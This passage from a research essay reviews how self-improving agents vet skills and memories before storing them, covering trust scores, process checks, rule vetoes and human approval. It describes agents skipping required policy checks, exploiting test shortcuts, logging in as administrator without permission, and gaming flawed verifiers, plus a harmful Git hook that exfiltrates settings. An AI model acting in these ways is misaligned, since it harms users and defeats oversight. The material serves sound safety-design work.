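They then removed one part of the system at a time. Removing the held-out replay lowered the final success rate by 10 points, the largest drop. Removing the combination test lowered it by 8 points, removing the language model's review by 4, and removing the format check by 2.

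These results probably overstate the benefit on new tasks, because the agent wrote its skills while working on the same 50 tasks. On 25 separate tasks, the agent succeeded 44% of the time with the gated library and 32% with three hand-written skills, a difference of three tasks. That comparison didn't include the ungated library. On 200 simpler tasks from another benchmark, the gated library reached 69.0% and the ungated one 65.5%. The study didn't test a version that stored skills only from successful attempts, so it doesn't show how much the replay adds to an ordinary success filter.

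Fourteen tasks are also too few to detect a mildly harmful skill reliably. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, and a new skill lowers this to 40%. If the agent runs each task once with the skill and once without it, the skill still has about a 37% chance of passing. With three runs each way, the chance is about 21%. More runs would lower it further, but each one requires running the whole agent again for every candidate skill.

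The paper's best argument for testing skills before storing them is that the damage from bad ones is hard to undo later. The agent writes new skills with the old ones in its prompt, so a mistake in one skill can spread to others. When Shang and colleagues removed eight harmful skills from the final ungated library, success rose only from 50% to 52%. Also removing every skill derived from those eight raised it to about 57%, still below the earlier peak of 62%. In one case, they deleted a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program Git, but two skills based on it remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

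Comparisons are harder when success is a matter of taste. *Designer-RSI* (2026) describes a graphic-design agent whose judge gives the same image different scores on different occasions. The system therefore has the judge compare designs made with and without a new skill, side by side and in both orders. When it revises an existing skill, it tests the new version against the old one on two past successes and two past failures. The past successes matter because a change that fixes one problem can break something that used to work.

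The same comparison can help an agent decide when to use a skill it already has. SkillApt, the system in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026), records paired results with and without each skill and uses them to predict when loading the skill will help. In one test, it succeeded on 91.3% of held-out cases while loading a skill in 26.3% of them. Loading a skill in every case did no better.

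### Keeping a record after storage

Replay requires tasks that the agent can safely repeat, which rules out many real ones, such as sending a customer a refund. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service, Zep Agent Skills, that doesn't run candidate skills. Running them would require a safe copy of each customer's system and access to its tools. Customers can run their own tests and report the results, but by default the service can admit a skill after a single verified success and then track how well it does.

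It counts a use only if a tool, a person or an outside system has verified the result, so the agent's own report isn't enough. From these counts it calculates a trust value, which is the lower end of a 95% Wilson confidence interval for the skill's success rate. For s successes in t uses, with p = s/t and z = 1.96, this is

trust = [p + z²/(2t) − z√(p(1 − p)/t + z²/(4t²))] / (1 + z²/t)

This is roughly the lowest long-run success rate still plausible given the record. A skill that succeeded in its only use has a success rate of 100% but a trust value of 0.21. A skill with 45 successes in 50 uses has a lower success rate, 90%, but a higher trust value, 0.79. A skill gains the service's highest status, "established", when its trust value reaches a threshold that the operator sets.

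The order of search results depends on a second number, the search weight. If n separate tasks supported the skill when the service wrote it, then

w = [k × n/(n + 1) + s] / (k + t)

The constant k sets how much the original support counts compared with later uses. The search multiplies w by a score for how well the skill's description matches the request, so successful skills move up the list and failing ones move down.

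In the main experiments, these skills raised the pass rates of three weaker models in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points. But Chalef and colleagues froze the library before those tests and listed its skills in the prompt instead of using the search. The results are evidence that the skills were useful, mostly on the tasks they came from, but the experiments didn't test the trust value or the search weight.

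A skill needs a long record to earn a high trust value, but agents can use it in the meantime. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and protects new skills from removal until they have enough uses. After that, it deletes a skill as harmful only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its usefulness is below zero. This prevents the system from discarding a good skill after a little bad luck, but a bad one can stay for a long time. Li notes that systems that judge skills by their later usefulness may similarly admit harmful skills before enough evidence accumulates.

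Records of use can find one problem that no test before storage can, which is an entry that becomes wrong later. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a simple score called Memory Worth. Each time the system retrieves a memory, it adds to one counter if the task succeeds and to another if it fails. The score is

Memory Worth = successes / (successes + failures)

In a simulation, one memory contained facts about Czechoslovakia that were correct for the first 100 tasks and out of date after that. Its score fell from about 0.97 to 0.17 by the end of 3,000 tasks, while the scores of three other memories ended between 0.73 and 0.77.

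One of those three did not help with the tasks, which shows the score's main weakness. The score measures whether a memory was present when tasks succeeded, not whether it contributed. In another simulation, Simsek gave one memory a true usefulness of 0.90 and another 0.05, and the system always retrieved them together. Both scored about 0.49. Their scores began to separate clearly only when the system retrieved the useful one alone in about 30% of cases.

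Difficult tasks cause the opposite error. When Simsek restricted some very useful memories to hard tasks, they scored badly because those tasks usually failed anyway. Across all the memories, the correlation between score and true usefulness was −0.33, so a system that deleted the lowest-scoring entries would have tended to delete the better ones. Calculating the scores on hard tasks alone raised the correlation only to 0.14. With randomly retrieved memories and no such difference in difficulty, it was 0.89. These figures come from simulations and will differ for real agents, but both errors are likely wherever agents retrieve several entries at once or face tasks of unequal difficulty.

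### Changing a skill's conditions to fit its results

A skill with a mixed record may be right for some tasks and wrong for others, so it may be better to change the conditions for using it. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches testable conditions to each skill, including when it applies, which steps it requires and which actions it forbids. After each attempt, the system compares these conditions with the result. If the agent met the conditions but failed, the conditions may be too loose. If it broke one but succeeded, they may be too strict, and a language model may propose relaxing them.

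A revision must keep certain protected parts of the skill and pass a test on past attempts. The test treats the conditions as a prediction of success or failure, and the new version can't do worse than the old one on any of three measures:

- how often the prediction is wrong;
- the share of successful attempts that the conditions reject;
- balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes they accept and the share of failures they reject.

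In ALFWorld, the full system succeeded on 95.3% of tasks. Without this test, it succeeded on 75.0%, and 9 of the 46 revisions it made were worse on at least one measure. When the system revised skills only after failures, it succeeded on 67.2%. Ma and colleagues also trained the model's weights during these experiments, so some of the differences may come from training.

Relaxing a condition after a success could remove a necessary safeguard. Suppose the railway's skill for cancelling tickets requires the agent to open the fare conditions, and the record contains 20 attempts. Ten agents opened them and succeeded. The other ten didn't, but nine of them still succeeded because the tickets were refundable. Dropping the requirement would lower the prediction's error rate from 45% to 5% and the share of successes rejected from 47% to zero.

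But balanced accuracy would fall from 76% to 50%, because the conditions would no longer reject the one failed attempt, so the revision would not pass. If all ten of the second group had held refundable tickets, the record would contain no failure to show that the requirement was needed, and Skill-V could remove it unless it was one of the protected parts. It would therefore be sensible for designers to protect required checks explicitly rather than rely on past results to preserve them.

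### Which flaws more runs can reveal

More runs help most with methods that often fail. They help less with the other flaws, and some kinds of repetition can make matters worse.

| Flaw | Original task again | Other tasks | With and without the entry | Record after storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False success | Finds it if the judge doesn't repeat its mistake | Often finds it | Often finds it | Finds it after several failures |
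| Method that often fails | Sometimes finds it | Usually finds it | Usually finds it if the entry makes results worse | Finds it after several failures |
| Shortcut that always passes | Misses it | Finds it only if the shortcut fails on the new tasks | May favour it | May raise its rank |
| Skipped check that was unnecessary this time | Misses it | Finds it if some tasks need the check | Finds it only if the entry causes extra failures | Finds it after a bad result, or never |
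| Rare harm | Almost always misses it | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Finds it only after harm occurs |
| Correct stopping counted as failure | Rejects it again | Rejects it again | May count it as harmful | Lowers its rank |

The table assumes that the same kind of success check labels every run. Even checks that test a routine on other tasks depend heavily on which tasks they use. Suppose that 10% of the railway's customers hold non-refundable tickets, and the system tests the unsafe cancellation routine on 14 requests chosen at random. There is a 23% chance that all 14 tickets are refundable and the routine passes every test. A designer who knows about the rule can avoid this by including several non-refundable tickets. Likewise, to catch the Wordle shortcut, some of the test games should leave out the answer file.

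Without such tests, the unsafe routine can have a very good record. On average, it will succeed for 45 of the first 50 customers, which gives it a trust value of 0.79. If success is judged by customer satisfaction, all 50 may count as successes, which would raise the trust value to 0.93.

The unsafe routine could then rank above a safer one in search results when both match a request equally well. Suppose the safer routine opens the fare conditions every time but takes longer, and 5 of its 50 uses run out of time. If each routine began with one supporting task and k is 10, the unsafe routine has a search weight of 0.92 and the safer one 0.83.

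The trust value of a method that rarely does harm can rise in the same way. If a method destroys data in 1% of uses, its first 50 uses will probably be harmless, which again gives a trust value of 0.93. Agents would then probably use it more often, until it destroyed data.

Repeated selection with a flawed check can have a much larger effect than it did in the Qwen Team's training runs. In a small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that an imperfect checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% during training, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions. The effect would probably be weaker in a library that only reorders its entries, because reordering can't create new shortcuts. But if agents also write new entries from the attempts that pass, a shortcut near the top of the list can lead to more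 entries like it.

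## Checking how the task was done before storing it

An attempt that skips a fare check or a backup can pass many result tests, because skipping these steps usually doesn't change the result. An admission rule has to check the trajectory to keep such attempts out of a library.

### Reasoning, evidence and permission

Process checks differ in what they test, so three agents could all give the right date for the last shampoo order and each fail a different check. The first opens every order, so it has all the evidence it needs, but it reasons badly and reports the date of a bottle of conditioner that happens to be in the same order as the shampoo. The second stops at the first shampoo it finds without checking that the list starts with the newest order, so it lacks the evidence for its answer. The third logs in as an administrator and reads the order table directly. Its reasoning is sound and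 its evidence is conclusive, but it doesn't have permission to look there.

A judge that looks for poor reasoning or missing evidence could reject the first two attempts and still admit the administrator login. This matters because the best-tested systems that read trajectories before storing anything mostly check reasoning and evidence.

### Hippo

Hippo, the memory system whose judge flagged lucky answers on WebArena, learns from several attempts at the same task. Song and colleagues describe the following steps:

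1. The agent retrieves the stored entries most similar to the task and selects one that applies, or none. It then makes eight separate attempts, all with the same memory.
2. A judge reads each attempt. It labels a successful attempt either genuine or a fluke, and it explains what went wrong in the flukes and failures. If the evidence is unclear, it labels a success genuine.
3. The model writes a short reflection on each fluke and failure.
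4. If all eight attempts were genuine successes, the memory stays as it is. Otherwise the model compares the attempts and writes one lesson. If most attempts were genuine successes, it turns the errors in the others into cautions. If only a few were, it looks for the decisions that set those few apart. If none were, it summarises what went wrong.
5. The model compares the lesson with similar entries already in memory. It discards duplicates, and where two pieces of advice conflict, it states when each applies. A new entry can replace an old one.

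In one task, the agent had to find the customer with the most completed orders. Some attempts got the right name from a general report that counts orders of every status, while another filtered the list to completed orders first. The judge accepted the answers from the general report as genuine, although that report isn't a reliable way to answer the question. But one of the reflections included advice to use the filter, and the final entry limited the general report to cases where every status counts. On a related task about the second-most completed orders, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts with this entry and in two of eight without memory.

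Hippo succeeded on 72.9% of WebArena attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 64.2% for the same model without memory and 64.0% for AWM. Hippo also had the highest overall score with each of the three other models tested.

These results don't isolate the process check, because Hippo differs from AWM in several ways. When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with the benchmark's plain success and failure labels, the success rate fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. Weighted by the number of tasks on each site, the average drop is about 3.6 points, which leaves Hippo roughly 5 points above the agent with no memory. The drop can't all be credited to catching flukes, because the change also removed the judge's explanations of ordinary failures.

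Comparing the attempts seems to have mattered more than replacing outdated entries. In a simpler version that only added entries, the success rate was 61.3% when the model summarised each attempt separately and 70.1% when it compared them. Replacing outdated entries added another 2.8 points.

The judge could also read WebArena's stored answers, which a deployed agent wouldn't have. In one task, the agent had to report how much a customer spent on home decoration on a certain day. Without memory, all eight attempts answered $260.69. The stored answer was $265.69, which includes $5 for shipping. With a memory entry from an earlier task containing an instruction to add each item's share of the shipping, all eight attempts gave the stored answer. The model had written that entry after eight failures, using explanations from the judge, which had access to the expected total. Without that access,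 the judge might not have flagged the missing shipping.

AWM and ReasoningBank also received the stored answers, so those answers don't explain Hippo's lead over them. On SWE-bench Verified, where the judge had access to neither the correct patch nor the official result, Hippo still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 81.5% to 88.5%.

### MemGuard

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, present a system that needs only one attempt per task and no stored answers. A language model, the verifier, reads the trajectory, the final output and any signals the agent itself could see, such as error messages. It gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria:

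- **task completion**, whether the visible evidence shows that the agent finished the task;
- **evidence consistency**, whether the agent's observations support its final output;
- **execution validity**, whether its commands and actions were valid;
- **generalisability**, whether the lesson could help with other tasks.

The system rescales each score v to run from 0 to 1 and averages the four:

R = ¼ × Σ (v − 1)/4

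If the verifier gives probabilities for several possible scores, the system uses the expected score. It also calculates a confidence value c from how stable and consistent the verdicts are. In uncertain cases, the verifier rereads the trajectory twice, once focusing on the evidence for the final output and once on what could go wrong.

An entry becomes active only if R is at least 0.70 and c is at least 0.60. Otherwise the system rejects it, keeps it as provisional or turns it into a warning. Provisional entries stay out of ordinary retrieval. The system stores warnings separately and gives them to the agent as conditions to check, not steps to follow.

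For example, an agent had to update a user's details in an admin table. It filtered the table, edited the first row and saved, and the site confirmed the change. But the agent never checked that the first row belonged to the right user. The verifier gave scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2, which makes R about 0.44. The system therefore stored a warning to confirm which user a row belongs to before editing it.

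None of the four criteria measures whether the agent followed the rules. Suppose the verifier evaluated the attempt in which the railway agent cancelled Anna's ticket without opening the fare conditions. The agent completed the task, its final message was true and every command was valid. If the attempt scored 5 on those three criteria, R would be 0.75 even with the lowest score for generalisability. The verifier's instructions tell it to fail an attempt that used "a harmful strategy", so it might reject this one. But its listed inputs don't include a separate policy document, and Wang and colleagues describe the system's purpose as keeping memories correct.

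MemGuard keeps the verifier's scores with each entry and uses them later to rank entries, settle conflicts and archive weak ones. To find out whether this matters, Wang and colleagues also tested a control that used the verifier once, to decide what to store. These are the success rates on WebArena:

| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Verifier used once | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 32.8% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 44.2% |
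| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 44.2% | 50.5% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 39.4% | 45.4% | 49.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 56.4% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 69.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that filtering once isn't the main source of the gain. That fits the results for Qwen-3.5-Plus, but for the other three models the single filter produced most of the improvement over ReasoningBank. On Terminal-Bench 2, however, the single filter added only 0.2 points for three of the four models. Wang and colleagues didn't test filtering by the verifier's task-completion score alone, so some of the filter's benefit may come from judging the result more accurately rather than from checking the steps.

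Storing an entry as provisional gives the system a second chance to catch the verifier's mistakes. When the researchers inspected 800 of the verifier's decisions, they found that it had wrongly accepted 60 attempts. Later safeguards kept 38 of the resulting entries from becoming active. The agent retrieved 18 of the other 22, and 12 of those influenced what it did. Six of the 12 were associated with a failed task.

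### Judging a single decision

Hippo and MemGuard judge whole attempts, so a successful attempt can still bring a bad step into memory. Anchor, the system presented in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), judges single decisions instead. After each task, a model picks up to five important decisions and labels each one good or bad, whether or not the task succeeded. The model writes a memory entry for each decision, and Anchor then tests the entry on the decision it came from.

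Anchor does this by calculating the probability of each possible action with and without the entry in the prompt. If the decision was good, the entry must make that action more likely, and the action must be the agent's first choice. If it was bad, the entry must make the action less likely or make the agent prefer an alternative. The entry must also change the probabilities by more than a set amount. In one experiment, most of the 2,785 candidates barely changed the probabilities, and some changed them in the wrong direction.

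With Qwen3.5-27B, Anchor succeeded on 96.3% of held-out ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.5% for the best alternative. But the test only shows that an entry has the intended influence. If the model labels canceling Anna's ticket a good decision, an entry that makes the agent more likely to cancel tickets will pass. The model also labels decisions after seeing how the task turned out, so the labels may have outcome bias.

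### A rule check as a veto

A check for permission needs a list of rules. Procedure-Aware Evaluation and AgentPex, the tools that found violations in successful customer-service conversations, already compare an agent's steps with a written policy. Their developers built them for evaluation, but a memory system could use a similar checker as a veto. Let K be the list of rules, and let V(τ, K) be 1 if the trajectory breaks none of them and 0 otherwise. The admission rule becomes

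A(x, τ) = store if C(x, end(τ)) = 1 and V(τ, K) = 1, and discard otherwise.

A veto is better here than another score in an average. If MemGuard had an equally weighted fifth criterion for compliance, an attempt with the lowest compliance score and perfect scores on the other four would still have an R of 0.80.

An attempt should be rejected only for breaking a rule that matters. If breaking any rule that AgentPex checked had been enough for rejection, only ten of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 perfect-scoring attempts would have been left to learn from. The others would often have been rejected for trivial violations.

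The checker doesn't have to be perfect. In the railway example, half of all attempts skipped the fare conditions, 90% of tickets were refundable, and 47% of the stored entries came from attempts without the check. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the attempts that skip it and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. The share falls to

(0.45 × 0.2) / (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 16%

For some rules, a simple program could do better. For example, it could search the trajectory to check that the agent opened a ticket's fare conditions before cancelling the ticket.

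The system should also apply the rules to the extracted entry, since an extraction module can drop a required step from a careful attempt. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such a check in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. Agents built a skill library while working through harmful and harmless tasks, then did three harmless tasks in a new session with only the library carried over. In one example, a user asks for a Git hook (a script that Git runs automatically) that sends private settings files to an outside address, and asks the agent to save it as the standard. Much later, in another session, the agent receives a request for only the standard hooks and installs the harmful one.

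All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm carried over into the new session. This is similar to what happens between Anna's ticket and Ben's in the railway example, except that the unsafe step here came from a malicious request, while the railway agent skips a check on its own.

Mao and colleagues' safeguard, SafeEvolve, has a critic that reads each new skill and its history, gives it a risk score and marks the unsafe passages. A second component can delete or narrow those passages but can't add text. The system accepts the edited skill if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise it stores the original with the critic's findings attached, so a risky skill can still be stored. Later searches rank risky skills lower, and the system retires a skill after enough harmful uses.

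With SafeEvolve, the agent caused harm in 4.0% of the new-session tasks, down from 21.3%. The edits also removed some steps that later tasks needed. Another version accepted an edit only if the skill still worked on harmless tasks. It reduced harm by 16.0 percentage points instead of 17.3, but kept the success rate on new-session tasks within 1.3 points of the unprotected system's.

The workflow from Anna's case is missing a step that the policy requires. Deleting unsafe text wouldn't repair it, because it contains none. A checker has to compare the workflow with the required steps to find the missing one, and something then has to add it.

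### Promotion gates

Storing an entry also broadens its role, since a record of what one agent did for Anna becomes advice for serving every customer. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, calls this a promotion. It argues that a successful task is a reason to keep a record of it but doesn't by itself authorise a general rule.

The proposed gate first checks whether each candidate is eligible, based on where it came from, what it would be allowed to do, privacy, cost and whether someone could undo the change. It then ranks the eligible candidates by usefulness. Because the eligibility check comes first, a very useful entry can't make up for a missing permission.

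The gate should also record:

- the candidates it considered;
- its evidence for accepting or rejecting each one;
- the role it gave the entry, and how much further the entry now applies than the original case;
- any failure or counterexample it left out.

Chen and colleagues note that a memory of successes can lack counterexamples, so the gate should look for them. For the railway, it should look for a case with a non-refundable ticket before approving a general cancellation workflow. The survey also suggests comparing the agent's behaviour on a fixed set of test cases with and without the new entry. Unlike the replay tests in the previous section, these tests would check for skipped confirmations, weaker refusals and wider use of tools, even if success rates stayed the same.

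This scheme separates permission to store an entry from permission to act on it. An entry might serve only as background information, as advice for planning, or as authority for an action, perhaps after confirmation. The railway could let its agent use the stored workflow to find a booking but not treat it as authority to cancel the ticket.

Such limits have some experimental support. Chen and colleagues report that labelling each memory with the authority behind it reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of cases in a benchmark called AuthMem-Bench. Success on authorised tasks hardly changed (39.7% before and 40.0% after). But this result covers only one part of the scheme, and Chen and colleagues present the search for counterexamples as a requirement, not as a defence shown to work from end to end.

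### Human approval and withdrawal

A person can approve either an entry or the actions an agent takes with it. Approving an entry takes less work because one decision covers every later use, but the reviewer needs the right information. The three-line workflow from Anna's case looks reasonable on its own. A reviewer would be more likely to find the fault if they also saw the company's policy and a list of the required steps that the original attempt left out.

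*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that, by default, a person must approve every action an agent can't undo while it is using an unverified skill. A person would therefore have to approve the cancellation of Ben's ticket. Once the skill is verified, the agent can take such actions without asking, but only if they were declared in the skill in advance. The protection therefore depends on how skills are verified. If 50 satisfied customers were enough, the unsafe workflow would probably qualify.

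Wang and colleagues also recommend human review for high-risk uses of MemGuard and a way to undo changes. Every check lets some bad entries through, and a good entry can become wrong when a website or policy changes. Li therefore distinguishes between checks made when an entry is written, checks made when an agent calls it, and regular sweeps of the whole library.

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) builds these later stages into a library for web agents. A workflow is provisional while the system validates it, released when agents can retrieve it, and retired when they no longer can. The system keeps retired workflows so someone can study or restore them. Each workflow is a notebook with a version history that records which code ran, which tests passed and what the screen showed. Repeated repairs trigger a review, and the library changes only if the new version passes validation.

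In repeated runs on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, SKILL.nb still succeeded on 91.7% of the tasks it had initially solved, 15.5 percentage points more than the next-best method. This is evidence of reliability but not of compliance with rules, which the experiment didn't test. The design could include a permission check, though, since each step can have a test that must pass before its code runs. For example, a railway could require proof that a ticket is refundable before the cancellation step. It would also have to change what happens when the test fails, because SKILL.nb then falls back to written instructions for the step, whereas an agent without permission should stop.

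Deleting an unsafe entry may not remove its influence, because the agent may already have written other entries based on it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend first isolating the entry and recording what was derived from it, then repairing or deleting the derived entries, and finally testing whether the original problem comes back. Deleting the unsafe entry first may destroy the evidence needed to find the others. Chen and colleagues also want users to be able to challenge an entry, and the system to suspend or reduce its influence during the review. Evidence that systems can repair derived entries is still sparse, according to the survey.

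### Objections to process checks

Reading a whole trajectory takes more tokens than comparing an answer with a stored one, but the difference can be small. MemGuard's verification and memory management used between 4% and 7% of all its tokens, and it used fewer tokens in total than ReasoningBank because its agents needed fewer steps. A system can also save tokens by running the success check first and reading only the attempts that pass.

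Song and colleagues report that Hippo costs an average of $2.17 per task, compared with $1.93 without memory, but both figures cover eight attempts at each task. An agent without memory that tried each task once would spend about $0.24, so learning this way costs roughly nine times as much. That could be worthwhile for a routine that thousands of later tasks will use, but probably not for one that is rarely needed. Repeating the task eight times also requires a safe copy of the environment.

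**Shared blind spots.** Hippo uses one model to do the task, judge the attempts and write the lessons, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the model's blind spots could keep bad advice in memory. As with success labels, a second judge helps only if its errors are fairly independent of the first one's. MemGuard kept its advantage over ReasoningBank in all eight tests with a verifier from a different model family, so the gain doesn't depend on using the same family. However, different models can still make the same mistakes.

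Permission checks can partly avoid the problem, because many rules concern events in the record. A program can check whether the agent opened the fare conditions before cancelling, without relying on a model's opinion of the agent's reasoning. But it can't tell whether the agent understood them, and a rule such as "issue refunds only in exceptional cases" still needs judgement.

A checker with only written rules would find no violation in the earlier database example, because nobody told the agent to make a backup. A language model can suggest missing rules, but AgentPex sometimes enforced steps that a model had predicted but the company had never required. It would be safer to have a person approve suggested rules before the checker can use them to reject anything.

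Requiring approval for irreversible actions also helps here, because it doesn't need a specific rule for each danger. An agent about to change the database would have to ask a person, who could notice that there was no backup and add a rule. This works only if the system recognises which actions are irreversible. It also takes people's time, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them carefully.

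**New methods.** Designers test results partly so that agents can find methods nobody expected, which a strict process check could reject. Suppose the railway's booking page starts to show whether a ticket is refundable. An agent could then check there instead of opening the fare conditions, but a program that requires it to open them would reject this careful attempt.

The checker could instead require the agent to have seen reliable evidence that the ticket was refundable before cancelling it. The agent could then choose its own route, but the checker would have to decide what counts as reliable evidence, which may bring back an LLM judge and its errors. Another option is to keep the strict program but store rejected attempts as provisional entries, excluded from ordinary retrieval until a person decides whether the method or the rule should change.
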